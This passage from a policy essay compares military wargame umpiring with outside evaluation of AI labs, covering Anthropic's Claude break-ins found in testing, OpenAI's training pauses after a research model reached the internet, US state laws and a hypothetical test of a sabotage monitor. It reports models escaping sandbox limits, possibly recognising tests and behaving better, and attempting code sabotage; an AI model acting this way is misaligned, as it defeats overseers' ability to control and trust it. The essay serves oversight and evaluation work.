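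METR's involvement helped Anthropic find a break-in it had missed, a benefit that did not depend on METR's opinions. After the first hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to show METR, it found a fourth in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's own model therefore did much of the checking, which is a reason for someone outside the company to recheck a sample.

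Anthropic claimed too much when it explained the incidents. According to Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the company told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from the letter. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration explained how the models reached the internet, but the company still had to find out why they behaved as they did there.

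Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem that more staff and money for METR would not solve. An auditor needs an agreed standard, but companies do not make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that the field can develop standards. The November redactions seriously hinder that.

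### Why David Robinson left OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

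Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI could fairly answer that real use exposes faults that no laboratory test would find. That defence is strong when a failure is small and reversible, but it weakens as the possible damage grows.

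His resignation is good evidence of pressure, because he saw the schedule from inside and gave up a senior job to criticise it, but it is not evidence that anyone rigged a test. In the reported passages he blames the culture rather than a missing rule, and he does not accuse OpenAI of altering a result or hiding a failure. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but nobody has reported a connection with his departure.

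### When the companies held back

A bad test result has sometimes changed what a company did. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Those organisations used it to secure their own software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

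Amodei counts the delay among the decisions that cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were costly but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. A restricted release can also be good publicity for a powerful product. There was evidence of danger, however. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Unlike the organisers of Millennium Challenge, who changed the result to keep to their plan, Anthropic publicised the worrying result and changed the product because of it.

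On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to Cotra, Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

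OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company changed after the September pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes made the next test harder to pass and left the failure on record, although changing the rules after a failure would look suspicious in a wargame.

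The pauses delayed OpenAI while it was competing to release better models, which is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always decide what a lab does. But they were short, and OpenAI itself decided when the problem was fixed. An outside evaluator could have made that decision more credible by checking the repair before training resumed on 1 October.

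## Which military safeguards carry over to AI labs

Most of the safeguards that protect military tests would also work at an AI company, but several need changes, and few are compulsory yet. For example, no US law required OpenAI to have an outsider check its repairs before it resumed training on 1 October.

### What is in force and what is only proposed

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three very similar. All three require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish transparency reports, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. Only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Advocates had pushed for audits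 in the other two states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but the final laws don't include them.

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should have independent outsiders evaluate the models that could do the most serious harm. A company can skip this if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

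The US federal government has so far obtained only promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out.

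Three bills in Congress would go further, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on private verification organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a law that includes evaluators inside labs, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has voluntarily taken first steps in that direction.

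| Safeguard | Verdict | In force, or law with a start date | Voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate umpires | Carries over with changes | Illinois audits, from 2028 | Evaluators inside labs: voluntary at Anthropic, compulsory under the SAFE AI Act |
| Pass criteria fixed beforehand | Carries over with changes | Published frameworks: California now, New York and Illinois from 2027 | Government safety standards under the SAFE AI Act |
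| First results kept | Carries over | Illinois rule on keeping redacted information, from 2027 | A complete log of every run |
| Reporting line outside management | Carries over for a regulator; a board alone is not enough | Reports to state officials | Board committees under the White House accord |
| Right to publish | Carries over with changes | Redacted audit reports in Illinois, from 2028 | METR's agreement with Anthropic |
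| Protection for testers and whistleblowers | Carries over with changes | Lawsuits over retaliation in California | Safe harbours for outside researchers |
| Payment that does not depend on the result | Carries over, but is too weak alone | Illinois ban on auditors' financial interests, from 2028 | Anthropic's draft federal bill |

### Reruns, changing models and models that recognise a test

Kernan could not repeat the landing in Millennium Challenge because he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. AI testers can repeat a test on an identical copy of the model, often for little more than the cost of the computing time. If a model fails on the first morning, the staff can record the failure and still run the remaining tests, so the main excuse for a reset no longer applies.

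Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, a company that can easily repeat a test can also report only its best result. Suppose that a safe model passes a test 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent, the same odds as in the earlier example of 200 military plans, and that half of all models are safe. If the company runs the test once and reports the result, a pass justifies 80 per cent confidence that the model is safe. If it runs the test five times and reports only the best run, almost every safe model passes, but so do 67 per cent of the unsafe ones (1 − 0.8⁵), and a pass justifies only about 60 per cent confidence. A pass in a wargame whose organisers overturn half of all failures justifies the same confidence, although the company, unlike the organisers, has not changed any result.

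If the company had promised beforehand to do the same five runs and require at least three passes, meeting that requirement would have justified 94 per cent confidence.

Extra runs only help against luck, however. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, it may do so in all five runs. Testers therefore need to compare the results with other evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

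A company may also keep training a model after the test, or change the safeguards, instructions and tools around it. A result applies only to the version tested, so the log has to identify that version, for instance with a digital fingerprint of the model's files and a copy of the settings. Illinois will require a new transparency report before a company deploys a substantially modified model, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The company will usually be the first to decide whether a change is substantial.

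The last difference is that AI labs compete with one another and control how much access testers get. An army testing its own plan loses little by showing an umpire everything, but an AI company may fear that an outside tester will carry its methods to a rival. Giving testers generous access may also delay the company's product while a less careful competitor releases one. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a legal duty on every large developer would ease the worry about delay.

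### Umpires inside the lab

The observers at Fort Irwin follow a brigade through the whole battle, but until recently outside AI evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can test those by sending questions to the finished model.

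Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. But the argument is sound, and the four break-ins by Claude models support it, since all four happened during testing. Separate umpires therefore carry over only if they can work inside the company during training, with nearly the same access as an employee.

Evaluators need more than access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that their expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A wargame umpire also needs expertise, because if he does not understand the weapons, he can only accept what the players tell him.

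The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the military model, because its evaluators would have superiors in the government and would test models before internal use as well as before release. The Illinois audit is narrower, because the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's framework requirements. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a move from asking companies to describe how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. That is a real improvement, but while such an audit could catch a control group that broke its own rules, it might well pass one that had written itself easy rules.

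### Fixed criteria and first results

Neither militaries nor AI companies should change the threshold for passing a test while the test is under way. AI companies will still need to correct bad thresholds as the science changes. They should be able to set a new threshold for the next model, but any model already in testing should have to meet the old one. If the old threshold is plainly mistaken, the company can report the result under both thresholds.

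None of the state laws appears to go that far. In Illinois, a company that materially changes its framework will have 30 days to publish the change and a justification, Skadden reports. It could therefore lower a threshold, release the model that had been failing it, and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. The public would still learn of the change, which is more than the Pentagon allowed for many of the rulings in Millennium Challenge, but only after the release that the threshold was supposed to control.

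Besides the pass mark, the criteria should state how many runs the testers will make, how long they will have, which tools the model may use, and what the company will do if the model fails. Without a stated response, a failure may lead only to a discussion.

Keeping the first result is the easiest safeguard to transfer. Computers can record every run automatically, while the umpires of 1934 had to reconstruct what hundreds of vehicles had done. In Illinois, companies will have to keep the unredacted information behind their published documents for five years, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This rule preserves what a company cut from a report, but the record of a run that nobody wrote up could still disappear. A complete log would prevent that if the evaluator or a regulator held a copy. Storing only one copy in one place would be risky.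 The Pentagon's test officials lost access to their own data for two months when a contract stopped.

### The board, the regulator and the problem of delay

Under the White House accord, each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company is keeping its commitments. A board can see everything and can postpone a release the same day, but it is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Its position is closer to that of Joint Forces Command, which ran the 2002 wargame, than to that of Congress. A tester who can report only to the board has no one else to appeal to if the directors choose to keep the release date.

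A regulator is a better final reader of an audit. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the audits and the companies' incident reports, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a large developer, so much of the law's effect will depend on whether companies fear the publicity.

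Anthropic has proposed a draft federal bill that would give evaluators a more direct line to the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and would not need the company's permission. But the duty covers only a short list of catastrophes, and the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. METR's complaint in October, that Anthropic's evidence could not rule out misalignment, would probably not have qualified. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop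 a dangerous model than it is now.

The usual objection to giving regulators more power is that slow evaluations could delay the release of useful models. Lawmakers can limit the delay by setting a deadline, but evaluators may not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require the US government's testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without waiting for the evaluation. The requirement would therefore work only if the centre had enough staff to finish on time, and it would give companies a reason to hand over their models late.

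Two changes would reduce the delay without giving up the test. Evaluators inside the company can do much of their work during training, so less remains at the end. The time allowed for testing should start only once they have the access that the plan promised. If they still run out of time, they should be able to call the result indeterminate, so that the company can't present an unfinished test as a pass. Inspectors can do the same after a spoiled mock attack on a reactor.

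The reforms also face delays. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. Illinois has a better reason to delay its audits, since few people yet know how to do them. MultiState notes that the wait gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise.

### Secrecy, security and the right to publish

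Evaluators need a right to publish their conclusions, or the company can do to them what the Pentagon did to Van Riper. But a right to publish everything does not carry over to AI labs. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Both claims are reasonable, but the company decides which passages they cover.

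A second person can check a lab's decision about what to redact. In its March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers could not see the redacted passages, but somebody outside Anthropic had judged whether the redactions were fair. Illinois will make part of this process compulsory by requiring companies to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days, according to Carahsoft.

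Details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard should go to a regulator and not be published. The same applies to commercial secrets, but a company should not be able to use them to hide the evaluator's conclusion. A finding such as "the monitoring missed a fifth of the attempts" is of little use to a competitor, so the evaluator should be free to publish it whatever else the company redacts.

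California's law also addresses the overclaiming that followed Millennium Challenge, since it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A press release that called a failed safeguard "validated" might break that rule, and the violation would be much easier to prove if an outsider had the first results.

Security is a more serious objection to embedded evaluators than secrecy, because each additional person with access is another whom a thief could bribe or deceive. The company can limit the danger by having evaluators work on company equipment, as METR's team of six does at Anthropic. An evaluator could still be dishonest, but companies already run that risk with large numbers of their own employees, and six more people who have passed the same checks add little to it. Dozens of evaluators from several organisations would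 add more, which is a reason to keep the teams small.

### Protecting the people who find faults

Van Riper could complain without risking his career because he had retired, but the officer who played his chief of staff could not. Employees of AI companies face the same risk as that officer. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California lets certain employees sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and they can seek legal fees and a court order to stop the retaliation. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover a salesperson or an ordinary engineer who discovered a rigged test. Illinois has added stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

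Unlike military red teams, outside researchers who buy access to a public AI model can lose their accounts or be sued for testing it, because trying to make it misbehave may break the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies voluntarily offer a legal safe harbour to researchers who act in good faith and follow the established rules for disclosing security flaws, and a technical safe harbour that protects those researchers' accounts.

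Longpre and colleagues regard who decides what counts as good faith as the most important condition. They object to leaving this "at the sole discretion" of the company, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. A company with that power can protect friendly critics and expel the rest. An independent panel could reject criminals posing as researchers as well as a company can, and it would have less reason to reject honest researchers.

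A protected researcher also needs somewhere to send the findings. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of report, and a shared system for passing each report to every developer it affects. The shared system suits AI particularly well, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on another's. All three proposals depend on companies choosing to adopt them.

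### Who should pay the evaluators

Wackenhut's fee at Y-12 depended partly on how well its guards performed. The simplest remedy is to forbid such payments, as Anthropic's draft bill does. Labs could pay evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Politico, quoted in Bot Mutiny). Illinois will bar auditors from having any financial interest in the developer, and Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

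These rules are necessary, but an evaluator with a fixed fee may still go easy on a company to get hired again, as Pentagon officials feared wargame contractors would.

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $400 million a year between them. An earlier federal draft described by the Institute for Law & AI would have authorised $100 million a year for the government's testing centre. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that frontier models were too dangerous to deploy could hurt that business, whatever the terms of its evaluation contract. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should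 be allowed to see.

It would be better for every large developer to pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to hire and rotate the evaluators. The companies would still pay for the evaluations but would no longer choose who does them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments might be quicker and more independent than those of a private industry built from nothing.

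Personal ties, like money, can compromise an evaluator's independence. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI labs. The field is small, and the people who understand these models best tend to know one another. Rotating evaluators and barring them from moving straight to a job at the company they evaluate would help, but would exclude some of the most knowledgeable people.

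Government evaluators would also be vulnerable to capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave up most of its own mock attacks after the industry asked it to, and a defence secretary ordered cuts to the Pentagon's test office. The best protection is probably to have two reviewers who depend on different people, such as a private evaluator inside the lab and a public agency that sees the full log.

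### A test protocol, from criteria to dissent

Suppose a company wants its staff to start using a new model to write software on 1 June. The company claims that its monitoring system will catch the model if it tries to sabotage the code.

On 1 March the company and an outside evaluator sign a short plan and send a copy to a regulator. A red team will stage 200 sabotage attempts over four weeks, and the monitor must catch at least 190. If it fails, staff may not use the model on important systems until the company has repaired the monitor and passed a new test. The company may retry only once, because each extra try gives an inadequate monitor another chance to pass by luck. A monitor that catches 93 per cent of attempts on average would pass a single test about one time in six, but with three tries it would pass at least once about 42 per cent of the time.

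In 2002, Joint Forces Command defined success in a way that left no room for rejecting the concept it was testing. An outsider who received a plan with that definition could have objected before the exercise began.

Next, the evaluator records the exact versions of the model and the monitor, and lists every restriction on the red team with the reason for it. The company asks the team to stay off a database of customer records. The evaluator agrees and notes that the test will not cover it. With a list like this, an outsider would have seen the restrictions on Red in Millennium Challenge, such as the ban on night attacks.

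The test begins on 15 March, and the monitor catches 164 attempts and misses 36. Every result goes automatically into a log that the company cannot edit. The engineers then discover that a faulty connection hid 14 of the missed attempts from the monitor. The evaluator confirms this, so the log now contains two failing results, 36 misses as the test ran and 22 if the monitor had caught all 14.

This step would have exposed the control group's decision to restore the fleet in 2002. The group could still have put the ships back so the paratroopers could take part, but its count of the losses would have appeared next to the computers' count, and it would have had to explain the difference.

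In the third week, a manager asks the red team to stop using a method that keeps working, because the company plans to block it anyway. Under the plan, nobody at the company may give the team orders, so the request goes to the evaluator, who refuses it and logs it. The same rule would have stopped the exercise director from bypassing Van Riper in 2002. An outside umpire might still have agreed to switch off Red's air defences so the transports could fly, but the log would have shown who asked for this and why.

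The company repairs the monitor. In May the red team tests it again with 200 new attempts, because the engineers have studied the old ones. This time the monitor misses nine and passes. The evaluator reports both tests in the order they happened.

The company drafts an announcement that the test has "validated" its monitoring. The evaluator reports in its summary that the monitor failed, the company repaired it, and it then caught 191 of 200 attempts of the kinds the red team tried. One red team member disagrees even with this summary. She noticed that the model's output in several of the May runs included remarks that the task looked like a test, and she thinks its attempts were clumsier as a result.

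The regulator receives her full dissent. The public version appears the same day as the company's announcement, without details that would help someone evade the monitor. Neither the company nor the evaluator may edit her conclusion. Under this rule, the public would have seen Van Riper's dissent, with military secrets removed, when the command first claimed success.
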